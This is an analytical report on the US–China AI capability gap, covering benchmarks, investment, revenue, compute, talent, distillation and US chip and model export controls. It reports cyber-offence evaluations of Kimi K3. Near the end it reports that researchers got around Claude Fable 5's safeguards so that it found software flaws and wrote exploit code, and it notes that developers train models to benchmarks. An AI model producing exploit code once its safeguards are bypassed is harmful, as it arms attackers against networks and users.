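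A week after the announcement, the British and American governments' testers published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covers two hacking tests. In ExploitBench, a model receives a version of the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine with a known flaw and has to build an attack that exploits the flaw. The most serious kind of attack lets the attacker run any program on the victim's machine. K3 never achieved this in 41 tasks, while the best models averaged 20 out of 41. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached 28.5.

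K3 did better than GLM-5.2 on both tests and completed the network attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the best models. The network had no defenders and raised no alarms, so completing the attack doesn't prove that K3 could break into a well-protected company. Moonshot's hosting arrangements also allowed only some of the usual tests, and the estimate of K3's overall cyber capability came from ExploitBench alone.

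Fedasiuk's claim is therefore right for web design and perhaps for much everyday work, but wrong for difficult mathematics and hacking. Someone choosing a model for an office could reasonably treat K3 as equal to the American models, but a government worried about attacks on its networks had good reason not to.

The blogger also estimated the lag by projecting forwards. Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and scaling01 estimated its ECI at 161. On their existing trend, Chinese models would reach that score in March 2027, 11 months later. Moonshot and Z.ai have each been improving faster than that overall trend, and at their own rates would reach it in December 2026, after about nine months. These projections assume that past rates of progress will continue, so they are much less certain than the backward-looking figures.

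### What has happened since July

The American lead over Moonshot's K3 soon widened again. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that K3 had fallen from third to ninth on Artificial Analysis by mid-September, after new releases from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI. A single release can move a country from near parity to well behind, or back again.

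Z.ai's GLM-5.3, announced in August, also came close to the frontier. Its Artificial Analysis score was 60, the same as K3's, compared with 61 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 63 for Claude Opus 5, according to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Z.ai considered the model so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it delayed releasing the weights by two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) considers whether such results from a fairly small model are real, and suggests that the simplest explanation is Z.ai's long experience.

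By late September, GLM-5.3's score on the index had dropped from 60 to 45 without any change to the model, because Artificial Analysis had revised the scale. The best American score was then 58, so the gap had grown from 3 points to 13, but those totals don't show how much of the increase came from American progress and how much from the revision. On 27 November, Tom's Hardware reported 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model. Artificial Analysis had changed its methods again in the weeks before, and Chinese models did slightly worse on some of the tests it had added, including one on how often a model makes things up.

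There is better evidence of a widening gap on the ECI, where GPT-6 Astra raised the record by 4.5 points in September, equal to almost four months of progress at the recent rate. A new American record widens the gap in points immediately, but the lag in months grows only day by day until a Chinese model catches up.

Bloomberg Intelligence's October figure suggests the opposite, but it is based on scores that are close together near the top of one set of tests. It is also consistent with Chinese models doing well on familiar kinds of problems and less well on long or difficult tasks. The nine-month figure in Tom's Hardware is a projection of what the lag might become if American companies succeed in preventing distillation.

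It is harder to tell whether the lag has shortened over several years. UK AISI's cyber results show it shrinking since 2025. CAISI's May chart showed the American lead growing, whereas the Artificial Analysis index showed a fairly constant gap, as The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* pointed out. On scaling01's trend lines, Chinese models overtake American ones on the Artificial Analysis index in late 2027 but never do so on the ECI. According to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026), people in the security world argue about how quickly China is catching up, not whether it is, but the measurements don't establish that it is. Zilan Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, argues that people still believe a Chinese victory is imminent because they combine test results with impressions about electricity, talent and data, although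 evaluations over the past year have consistently shown Chinese models behind.

### How far to trust the measurements

Developers can train their models to score well on public benchmarks. Epoch AI suspects that makers of open-weight models do this more, because their models tend to do worse than closed models on private benchmarks. Coding results for Z.ai's GLM-5.2 provide some support. Z.ai's own results placed the model between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI measured it at 42% on PortBench, against 61% for Opus 4.8.

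PortBench is weaker evidence than it seems that DeepSeek trained for public benchmarks. In CAISI's results, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar overall ability, scored almost the same on both the public programming benchmark (74% and 73%) and the private one, PortBench (44% and 41%). If DeepSeek had trained for the public test much more than OpenAI had, V4 Pro should have fallen behind on the private one, but it didn't. PortBench may just be harder for any model at that level. The hacking puzzles also weaken the case for such training, since CAISI describes that benchmark as public and V4 Pro was still far behind on it.

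Outsiders can't check private tests, however. Until CAISI publishes more about PortBench, they can't look for mistakes in its tasks or run it on another model. As precautions, CAISI fixed its list of benchmarks before it saw the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's published score on a science benchmark to check that it was running the model properly. Most of the evidence for the eight-month gap also comes from tests that others can repeat. CAISI gave equal weight to each of the five areas and to each benchmark within an area, so across the nine benchmarks, the private tests ARC-AGI-2 and PortBench count for about a fifth and a tenth of the total.

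CAISI is also part of a government that competes with China, and The Decoder suggests that it "likely has its own political agenda". CAISI's language has sometimes encouraged this suspicion. When it published its 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek, it said the company's models lagged in performance, cost, security and adoption, and warned of risks to American national security. But it isn't obvious which result the US government would prefer, because a long lag suggests that American policy is working, while a short one helps officials who want stricter export controls.

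CAISI has also published findings that favour Chinese developers. V4 Pro was cheaper to use than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, and GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world at its release. Epoch, a private organisation, found a similar average lag with different methods. UK AISI belongs to an American ally, so its agreement with CAISI is less independent than it might seem. Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek benefit from a small gap because it attracts customers, so their published comparisons deserve at least as much caution as CAISI's.

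The most serious difficulty in measuring the gap is that public rankings leave out unreleased models. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show how large the effect can be, because they include Claude Mythos Preview, which the general public couldn't use. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.2 scored 21%, GPT-5.5 scored 41% and Mythos Preview scored 57%. GLM-5.2 was therefore 36 points behind Mythos Preview, nearly twice its 20-point gap with GPT-5.5, the best public model in the comparison.

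Anthropic's employees had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, according to scaling01, though it may not have been the version that outside organisations later received. Fable 5, which scored about the same on the ECI, reached the public in June, three and a half months after that date. Chinese developers may hold models back too, but the known example, Z.ai's delay of GLM-5.3's weights, lasted two weeks. If that difference is typical, a five-month lag between public releases could mean a lag of about eight months between the dates when developers first had the models in-house.

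## Why do American developers lead, and how do Chinese developers stay close?

American developers lead mainly because they can pay for much more computing power. They raise more from investors than Chinese developers do, and the two largest, OpenAI and Anthropic, earn about ten times as much as China's six leading developers combined. There is good evidence that money is a cause, but the evidence on talent is patchier. China is ahead in published research, patents and electricity supply. Chinese developers stay close because matching a level of capability costs much less than reaching it first.

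### Investment

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts private AI investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to one. These figures overstate the difference in what developers can spend, because they omit state funds and large companies' spending on AI from their own income.

State funds matter more in China than in the US, but they don't close much of the investment gap. The research firm Rhodium Group estimates that state-owned funds and related bodies supplied about 25% of direct investment in Chinese AI in 2026, according to 凤凰网's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026). If the share was similar in 2025 and Stanford's figure excludes all state money, adding it would raise the Chinese total to about $16.5 billion and lower the US–China ratio to 17 to one. The state plays a larger role in chips and servers, where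 state investors provided 47% of the money and banks, most of them state-owned, provided another 14%. It is also becoming more involved with AI developers. Caixin Global (2026) reports that China's national chip fund was invited to join DeepSeek's financing.

Spending within large firms makes a bigger difference. Rhodium estimates that Chinese companies invested 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) in AI infrastructure in 2026, more than twice as much as the year before, and that American data-centre investment came to about $800 billion. The ratio is just under six to one. The true ratio for AI could be lower, because the American figure also covers data-centre work unrelated to AI.

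The 2025 figures are also out of date. Z.ai, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot together raised about 9 billion yuan from private equity and venture capital in 2025, then 179 billion yuan (about $27 billion) from private investors and share listings in the first eight months of 2026. The 2026 total is more than twice Stanford's figure for all private AI investment in China in 2025, although Stanford may treat share listings differently.

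American companies still have an advantage in financing. Five of the largest cloud and internet companies took on $163 billion of net debt in the first half of 2026, up from $90 billion in all of 2025. Chinese companies depend more on share sales and bank loans, and AI spending is reducing their cash. The combined free cash flow of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu fell from 170 billion yuan in the first half of 2025 to minus 16 billion a year later. Bamboo Works' *China's AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment* reports that Alibaba's capital spending rose by 75% in the April–June quarter while its net profit fell by 75%. Alibaba then sold about $10.2 billion of new shares to fund more AI development.

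### Revenue

Developers increasingly pay for compute out of their revenue. Epoch AI's October 2026 report *How do Chinese AI companies make money?* compares the six leading Chinese developers with OpenAI and Anthropic. The figures below come from 张's account of that report, *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？* They are annualised, which usually means the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve.

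| Developer | Annualised AI revenue, September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | about $65 billion |
| OpenAI | about $40 billion |
| ByteDance | about $4 billion |
| Alibaba | about $2.4 billion |
| Z.ai | about $1.8 billion |
| Moonshot | about $1 billion |
| DeepSeek | about $1 billion |
| MiniMax | about $0.8 billion |

Rhodium reached almost the same ratio in September, though it estimated DeepSeek's revenue at only half a billion dollars, according to Exame's *OpenAI e Anthropic faturam 10 vezes mais que todas as IAs chinesas* (2026). The figures for ByteDance and Alibaba are the weakest, because they mostly cover paid access to models. Alibaba's wider category of AI-related products brought in $1.8 billion in the second quarter alone, or about $7.3 billion a year. Using that figure raises the Chinese total from about 10% to 15% of the American one, but the American total leaves out Google,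 Meta and SpaceXAI.

Chinese developers have many users. ByteDance's Doubao has about 380 million a month, and DeepSeek has about 130 million. Chinese users are about as willing to pay as ChatGPT's users, but they pay less. About 6% of the users of MiniMax's apps paid in the first nine months of 2025, compared with about 5% of ChatGPT's users. A standard subscription to MiniMax's video generator costs as little as 55 yuan (about $8), while ChatGPT Plus starts at $20. MiniMax's apps kept less than 5% of their revenue after direct costs.

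The price difference is larger for companies that pay by use. Chinese models cost $0.04 to $0.50 per task and Anthropic's Claude models roughly $2 to $4, according to Artificial Analysis data cited by Rhodium and reported in Expansión's *Los modelos chinos de IA generan 10 veces menos ingresos* (2026). On OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers choose among models, Chinese models process 46% of all text and American models 36%. Exame reports that Anthropic handles 15% of the text but receives more than half of the money. Customers will evidently pay much more for a better model on some tasks, so even a lead of a few months is very valuable.

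OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August, according to Epoch AI (2026). Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. That quarter's spending was almost as much as the six Chinese developers together earn in a year.

The largest Chinese companies have other ways to fund their models. ByteDance's video generator has made short dramas much cheaper to produce, and about 128,000 came out in the first quarter of 2026, compared with about 33,000 in all of 2025. Their producers then buy advertising on Douyin, ByteDance's video app, so ByteDance earns money from the model without charging much for it. Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax have no such business.

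### Compute

Nobody can calculate each country's share of frontier training compute with much confidence. Stanford HAI finds that American models have used more training compute than Chinese ones, but warns that the recent comparison is not fully reliable because American developers have stopped reporting their figures. The nearest substitute is the location of large AI computing clusters. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) found that about 75% of the computing performance in its dataset was in the United States and 15% in China. The dataset covers only a minority of the world's clusters, but its five-to-one ratio is close to Rhodium's ratio for infrastructure spending. The number of data centres (5,427 in the United States and 449 in China) is a worse guide because it doesn't reflect their size.

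OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI train mostly on Nvidia's chips. Google trains Gemini on TPUs, chips it designs itself, and Anthropic uses chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon. The supply is growing quickly. Broadcom, which helps Google produce TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI estimates that these have as much computing power as two million Nvidia H100 chips, or about an eighth of the global AI computing capacity Stanford counted at the end of 2025.

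In *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*, Wu, Denain and Ho (2026) inferred from the skills companies sought that Chinese developers also still rely on Nvidia while they try out domestic chips. American export controls limit what they can buy. Meituan, a food-delivery company, claims to have trained a model with 1.6 trillion parameters entirely on Chinese chips, according to Fortune (2026). If true, Chinese chips can handle a very large training run, but that doesn't establish what the run cost or how many chips Meituan could get for the next one.

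A developer without large amounts of compute has little chance of leading, but several developers have it and still don't lead. By Epoch's estimates, Grok 4 took far more compute to train than GPT-5, which scores higher. Meta has one of the largest budgets in the industry but has never had the highest-scoring model. It is harder to measure what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do better with similar resources, but part of the answer must be the people they employ.

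### People

The United States has long attracted researchers educated in other countries. In MacroPolo's *Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, which uses papers from a leading conference in 2022, 47% of top-tier researchers had earned their first degree in China and 18% in the United States. But 42% worked in the United States and 28% in China. Three years earlier, those shares were 59% and 11%, so by 2022 China was keeping or drawing back many more of its researchers. These figures do not cover the years since ChatGPT's release, when pay and competition for researchers rose sharply.

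China has a large supply of new AI researchers, and their salaries are low. Fortune (2026) reports that China trains one and a half to two times as many AI-relevant PhDs as the United States, and that its AI engineers earn about $57,000 a year. A Chinese developer can therefore hire several engineers for the salary of one American engineer. These lower salaries make up for some of the shortage of capital, but hiring more engineers cannot replace the chips needed for experiments.

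Stanford HAI reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, but the underlying data measure net inflow, the number who arrive minus the number who leave. Net inflow averaged 325 in 2022 and 26 in 2025. Some of the fall could come from more people leaving, so the data don't show that arrivals fell by 89%.

The fall also matters less for today's lead than it sounds. If these averages are monthly, as the chart's label suggests, even the peak was only about 3,900 people a year, while about 220,000 people in the dataset work in the United States. The lower inflow would take years to change that total much. Zeki, which supplied the data, also tracks only talent outside China, so its figures can't show whether Chinese researchers are staying at home, which would matter most here.

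### Research output and electricity

China produced 17.8% of the world's AI publications in 2024 and received 20.6% of citations, while the United States produced 7.3% and received 12.6%. Stanford counted only publications in English and could not assign 39% of them to any country. The 100 most-cited papers of 2024 were more evenly divided. Of these, 46 had American authors and 41 had Chinese ones, compared with 64 and 33 in 2021.

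China's lead in AI patents is much larger but less significant. China received 74% of those granted in 2024, while the United States received 12%. But American patents receive 52% of the citations in later patents, and Chinese patents receive 30%. About 44% of Chinese AI patents have never been cited, compared with 19% of American ones.

China's research output has not given it the lead in models, probably because papers and patents no longer contain much of what frontier developers know. Companies made more than 90% of the notable models of 2025, but they contributed six of the 100 most-cited papers in 2024, down from 19 in 2022. China's output is better evidence that it has many capable researchers than that it knows how to build the strongest model.

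Electricity is a clearer Chinese advantage. China had more than 3,300 gigawatts of generating capacity at the end of 2024, and the United States had about 1,300. Stanford estimates that all the world's AI data centres could draw about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025, less than 1% of China's capacity. Chinese developers run short of chips well before they run short of power. The advantage would become important if they could get enough chips while American companies were still waiting for grid connections.

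### Why a large gap in compute can be a small gap in time

A developer with a sixth of the leader's compute can be less than a year behind. Suppose that both developers' compute grows by a factor of 3.3 each year, the rate Stanford gives for the world's AI computing capacity, and that better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year. The second rate is a rough assumption, and estimates vary. A model that takes the leader 100 units of compute today would take about 33 units in a year, when the follower's compute would have grown from 17 units to 55. The follower would have enough compute to train the model after ln 6 / ln(3.3 × 3) years, or a little over nine months. With a tenth of the leader's compute, it would need about a year.

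The lags measured in 2026, mostly four to eight months, are shorter than this. The assumptions are too loose to conclude much from the difference, but it is consistent with the follower gaining by copying. The follower also benefits from better methods only if it discovers them or learns them from someone else.

Many of the methods are public. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all of these models, in 2017. Since then American developers have become more secretive, and 80 of the 95 notable models in Stanford's first count for 2025 were released without their training code. But a competitor can learn a lot just from seeing that something works. OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained them. Four months later DeepSeek released a reasoning model, R1, and published its training method.

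Chinese developers also learn from one another. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, notes that Chinese developers publish details of their models. Moonshot's Kimi K2, for instance, uses a design close to that of DeepSeek-V3. American developers can read these details too, but they usually have less to learn from them.

Some evidence suggests that knowledge moves between the two countries less easily than this implies. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026) compares the links between countries' researchers with those expected if countries of the same size and activity collaborated and cited at random. Between 2000 and 2021, collaboration and citation between American and Chinese researchers fell increasingly below the expected level, even though the number of joint papers and citations grew.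 The study covers nearly two million papers, most of them far from the frontier, and its data on the two countries end before ChatGPT was released.

Chinese developers have also designed their models to need less compute. DeepSeek-V3 consists of many small networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them, so it uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters per token. Training it takes more than 90% less compute per token than training a model of the same size that uses every parameter. Stanford HAI estimates that training V3 caused about 600 tonnes of carbon emissions, compared with 8,930 for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, released five months earlier. Emissions depend on the local power supply as well as compute, so this comparison is only a rough indication of the saving.

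The Swiss bank UBS estimates that leading Chinese models cost about a tenth as much to train as comparable foreign ones, according to TechNode (2026). Some of the saving comes from greater efficiency, but some comes from following a leader. A developer's total costs include failed experiments, and a follower can skip many of those because the leader has already run them.

### Why Chinese developers release open weights

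A developer that releases its model's weights can gain users even if it doesn't have the chips to serve them. A foreign company can also use the model without sending its data to China. BOFIT's *Weekly Review 34/2026* (2026), from the Bank of Finland's research institute on emerging economies, mentions media reports that Siemens and other European firms have been trying out Chinese open-weight models. Four of the five best open-weight models at the time were Chinese.

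Letting other companies serve its models also leaves DeepSeek more compute for training. 张 reports that DeepSeek uses more than 70% of its compute to train models. It keeps an estimated 70 to 80% of its revenue from the V4 models after direct costs.

Alibaba has another reason to release open models for free, because they can attract customers to its paid cloud services. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, says that the spread of open models increases demand for those services. Alibaba's revenue from AI cloud and computing services reached $7.1 billion in the second quarter of 2026, far more than it earns from access to its models.

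A developer that releases a model's weights can lose customers to competitors selling the same model. On 26 August 2026, Z.ai offered GLM-5.3 Flash on OpenRouter at half price and released its weights. Other companies were selling it within hours, and 12 were doing so a day later. By 15 September there were 26, eight of which charged less than Z.ai. Total use of the model had grown by 17%, but Z.ai's share of it had fallen from 88% to 22%. DeepSeek similarly receives only about 8% of what customers spend on its models.

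Chinese developers have started to look for a compromise between releasing their models openly and earning money from them. Moonshot released Kimi K3 under a licence that requires a separate agreement from any company that sells access to the model and has annualised revenue above $20 million. Reuters reports that Moonshot wants up to 30% of what Microsoft, Amazon and Google earn from the model. The licence may be hard to enforce because it isn't clear that copyright protects a model's weights, at least in the United States, where copyright normally requires a human author. Z.ai has signed revenue-sharing deals with several cloud companies.

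USCC's paper does not settle whether Chinese developers release open models by choice or necessity. The revenue figures suggest necessity plays a large part for the smaller companies. Alibaba already keeps its best model closed, and others may do the same if they get enough chips to serve their own customers.

### Distillation

Training on a stronger model's outputs can save a developer a lot of work. The stronger model supplies worked solutions, which would be slow and expensive for people to write, or grades the weaker model's attempts. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about companies that train on the outputs of a competitor's model in violation of the competitor's terms of service.

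In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, called the evidence substantial. Anthropic made the most detailed accusation in February 2026, saying that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. Rai (2026) reports in *Why China's Affordable AI Is a Worry for Silicon Valley* that American developers have since begun to work together against such practices. Rai got no reply from three Chinese companies.

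DeepSeek has denied part of the charge. When *Nature* published DeepSeek's paper on R1 in September 2025, the company said R1 had not learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that the underlying model had been trained on web pages, some of which may contain text from other companies' models. The denial doesn't cover the later activity Anthropic describes. The Chinese government rejects the accusations.

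Anthropic's figures come from its own records, so outsiders can't check them, and the company has argued publicly for tighter controls on exports to China. Still, the accusation is specific, and someone is very likely doing this, given how cheap and useful it is.

The figures also give some idea of how much distillation could explain. If each of the 16 million answers contained 2,000 tokens, the total would be 32 billion tokens, less than half a percent of the tens of trillions that leading models train on. A developer could not build a model's general knowledge from so little text, and Stanford HAI finds no firm evidence that AI-written text can fully replace real data in the first and largest stage of training. But Stanford finds that AI-written examples do help in the later stages, when a developer teaches the model to reason and use tools, so a few million good examples could matter a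 great deal there.

Distillation also has limits as a way to catch up, because a developer can only copy from models it can access, and American companies keep some of their best models in-house for months. Tom's Hardware projected that Chinese developers would be nine months behind without distillation, which is two or three months more than most recent measurements. That difference is a reasonable guess at how much distillation contributes. Chinese developers would still need their own chips, engineers and training methods to stay within nine months.

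### Will the lag stay the same, widen or disappear?

In the calculation above, the lag stays constant as long as the follower keeps the same fraction of the leader's compute. This is the best argument for a stable lag, and copying strengthens it. A developer that falls further behind has more proven methods and stronger public models to learn from, and it has less to copy as it catches up. The lag has moved up and down a lot since 2023, but Chinese developers have neither fallen far behind nor taken the lead.

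One argument for a widening lag is that better models bring in more revenue, which buys more compute, which produces better models. Logan Wright, a co-author of Rhodium's study, said that the mismatch in financing would make it "much harder" for Chinese frontier developers to grow sustainably. They depend on a favourable stock market, and such markets have rarely lasted in China. AI systems that help with research could add to the leader's advantage. Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at public prices, had recently been doubling about every month. If these tools greatly speed up research, the company with the best unreleased model and the most compute to run it will gain the most, and nobody outside the company can distill that model.

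Convergence is plausible if China's main shortage is chips and the shortage eases. China already has the electricity, the engineers and a strong research base, and the United States could not quickly match its power supply or its number of new PhDs. The Chinese developer Z.ai increased its annualised revenue about twentyfold between January and August 2026. American developers could also lose revenue if customers decide that cheaper models are good enough for most work. TechNode reports that companies are beginning to use expensive models for complex tasks and cheap ones for repetitive work. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) describes the belief in Washington that the United States could "lock in" its advantage as hubris.

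Over the next year or two, Chinese developers seem most likely to stay about as far behind as they are now, and more likely to fall further behind than to catch up. Rhodium expects Chinese infrastructure investment to reach about $193 billion in 2027, an increase of 39%. That would narrow the ratio of American to Chinese investment only if American investment stayed below about $1.1 trillion. Chinese companies would also need to be able to buy or make chips as good as their American competitors'.

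## Do American export controls preserve the lead?

American export controls probably preserve part of the lead, but more likely a few months of it than a few years. They leave Chinese developers with less computing power than they could otherwise buy, and developers with less tend to fall behind. The effect is hard to measure because nobody can observe what Chinese developers would have achieved with unrestricted access to American chips. The US government has also changed its rules so often that no version has had long to work.

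### How a shortage of chips becomes a shortage of capability

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps the list of items that need an export licence and decides on applications. Where the rules set a "presumption of denial", BIS normally refuses them.

The two entries on the list that matter most for AI cover the most powerful AI chips and the servers that contain them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rates a chip mainly by its total processing performance (TPP), the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. Other entries cover the machines that make advanced chips and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory beside the processor in an AI chip. BIS says it aims to limit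 China's ability both to buy advanced chips and to make them. If the controls only stopped China from buying chips, the shortage would end once Chinese factories caught up.

According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), exporters in the autumn of 2026 needed a licence to send advanced chips to about 40 countries. They also needed one to supply them to any company, anywhere, whose head office or ultimate parent was in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The rules also apply to foreign chip factories that use American technology.

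A developer with too few chips has to train a smaller model, use less data or wait longer. It also can't run as many experiments, so it is slower to find out which training methods work. After release it can't serve as many customers, which leaves it with less revenue to spend on the next model.

Export controls take time to have an effect, because chips last for years and a developer can keep using the ones it bought before a rule came in. Controls on chipmaking machines take even longer, because a factory can keep producing chips with the machines it already has.

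### The rules from 2022 to early 2026

The first broad controls, issued on 7 October 2022, covered chips that exceeded limits on both computing power and the speed at which they exchange data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which had the H100's computing power for AI but slower connections. Chinese companies could buy it legally until October 2023. DeepSeek used H800s for its V3 and R1 models (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026, *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*).

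On 17 October 2023 BIS replaced its connection-speed test with one based on performance density (TPP divided by chip area). Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* reports that the new rules also covered more chipmaking equipment and extended licence requirements to 43 countries, to stop Chinese buyers from getting chips through intermediaries. In December 2024 BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking tools, and claimed authority over more foreign-made products, according to the law firm Covington (2024).

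Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, to fit the 2023 limits. Its TPP is only about 2,400, but its fast memory makes it useful for running models. In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, and the company took a charge of several billion dollars for unsold stock. In July the administration said it would grant licences.

In December 2025 President Trump went further, announcing that the United States would allow sales to China of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. BIS now considers applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The exporter has to certify that American customers will not face delays,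 and an independent American laboratory has to test each shipment. Shipments of a product to China may not exceed half the number sold for use in the United States, which is not a very tight cap.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, said that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem" (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). The idea is that Chinese developers who keep using Nvidia's chips and software will be slower to switch to Chinese ones. However, the H200 matches the computing power of the H800, which the United States banned in 2023, and has faster memory and connections. The new limits still exclude Nvidia's B200, which has a TPP of about 36,000. In effect, the policy has moved from denying China strong AI chips to keeping it a generation behind.

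### Chinese companies' access to chips abroad

Chinese companies have also obtained American chips through smuggling, foreign subsidiaries and rented data centres. In January 2025 Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that ByteDance was a top customer of several cloud companies, including Oracle and Google. He also said that Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. Patel attributed a lot of that capacity to ByteDance and other Chinese firms, though some of it belonged to American companies such as Microsoft.

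The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have capped chip imports for most countries. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. That left some exporters unsure whether they still needed a licence to supply Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. BIS stated in guidance issued on 31 May 2026 that they did.

Accounts of the year in between differ. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that the Commerce Department itself had created the opening. A spokesperson for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told Quartz (2026) that the requirement had been in place since 2023. The documents support BIS on the law. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, a legal summary from 2025, listed the requirement among the controls that BIS had not announced plans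 to change, and the January 2026 rule on the H200 repeated the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' foreign operations. But exporters may well have acted on doubts about whether the requirement applied. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) describes the guidance as closing an ambiguity. The number of chips shipped is unknown, and BIS (2026) also allowed legitimate data-centre operators to keep using the chips they had.

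The guidance still left Chinese companies free to rent chips from someone else's data centre. BIS addressed this in a rule released on 16 November 2026 and scheduled to take effect on publication on 19 November. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre that will provide more than 12 million TPP to a company headquartered in China, Macau or an arms-embargoed country. The limit applies to one data centre or to several linked ones. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the rule also applies if the data centre serves an intermediary that trains models for a Chinese company. If the data centre refuses to provide information about its customers, BIS will presume that the supplier knew of a prohibited use.

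The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers likely transit points to restricted buyers. Recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt if they report monthly, so an American cloud company can keep expanding in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian one. Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power* reports that BIS will judge applications partly by how well each country enforces export controls and cooperates with the bureau. Shortly beforehand, Malaysia's trade minister had said that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

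Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days from the start date, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Systems that only recommend products or content are exempt, so a Chinese shopping or video app can still rent chips for that purpose.

Twelve million TPP is equivalent to about 750 H100s. Running for three months at 40% of their peak speed, these chips would perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is roughly a ninth of Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train GPT-4, which was released in 2023, and less than a two-hundredth of its estimate for Grok 4. A Chinese developer could use the permitted amount for experiments or to serve a modest number of customers, but not to train a frontier model.

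Under the rule, a company could apparently still rent 700 chips at each of several data centres that have no link to one another. This would be inconvenient for training but adequate for serving customers. The rule also does not seem to cover rented chips that have never left the United States, because BIS controls exports and transfers of chips abroad.

### Controls on the models themselves

A government can also restrict access to a finished model, which affects users directly but does little to stop a competitor from training its own. The Biden rule would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. In June 2026 the Trump administration went further and restricted use of a model that stayed on its developer's computers.

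Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and Mythos 5, its less restricted counterpart, to selected organisations. Three days later the Commerce Department sent the company a letter. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter meant Anthropic needed a licence to provide either model to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg Law that Commerce had sent it (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had to cut off all its customers to comply, and its later account says it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

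The concern was cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had got around Fable's safeguards and made it find several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says every other model it tested could produce the same code, including Kimi K2.7 from China's Moonshot. If so, the order did not keep that particular ability from China. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, and Commerce's letter gave no details of the security concern.

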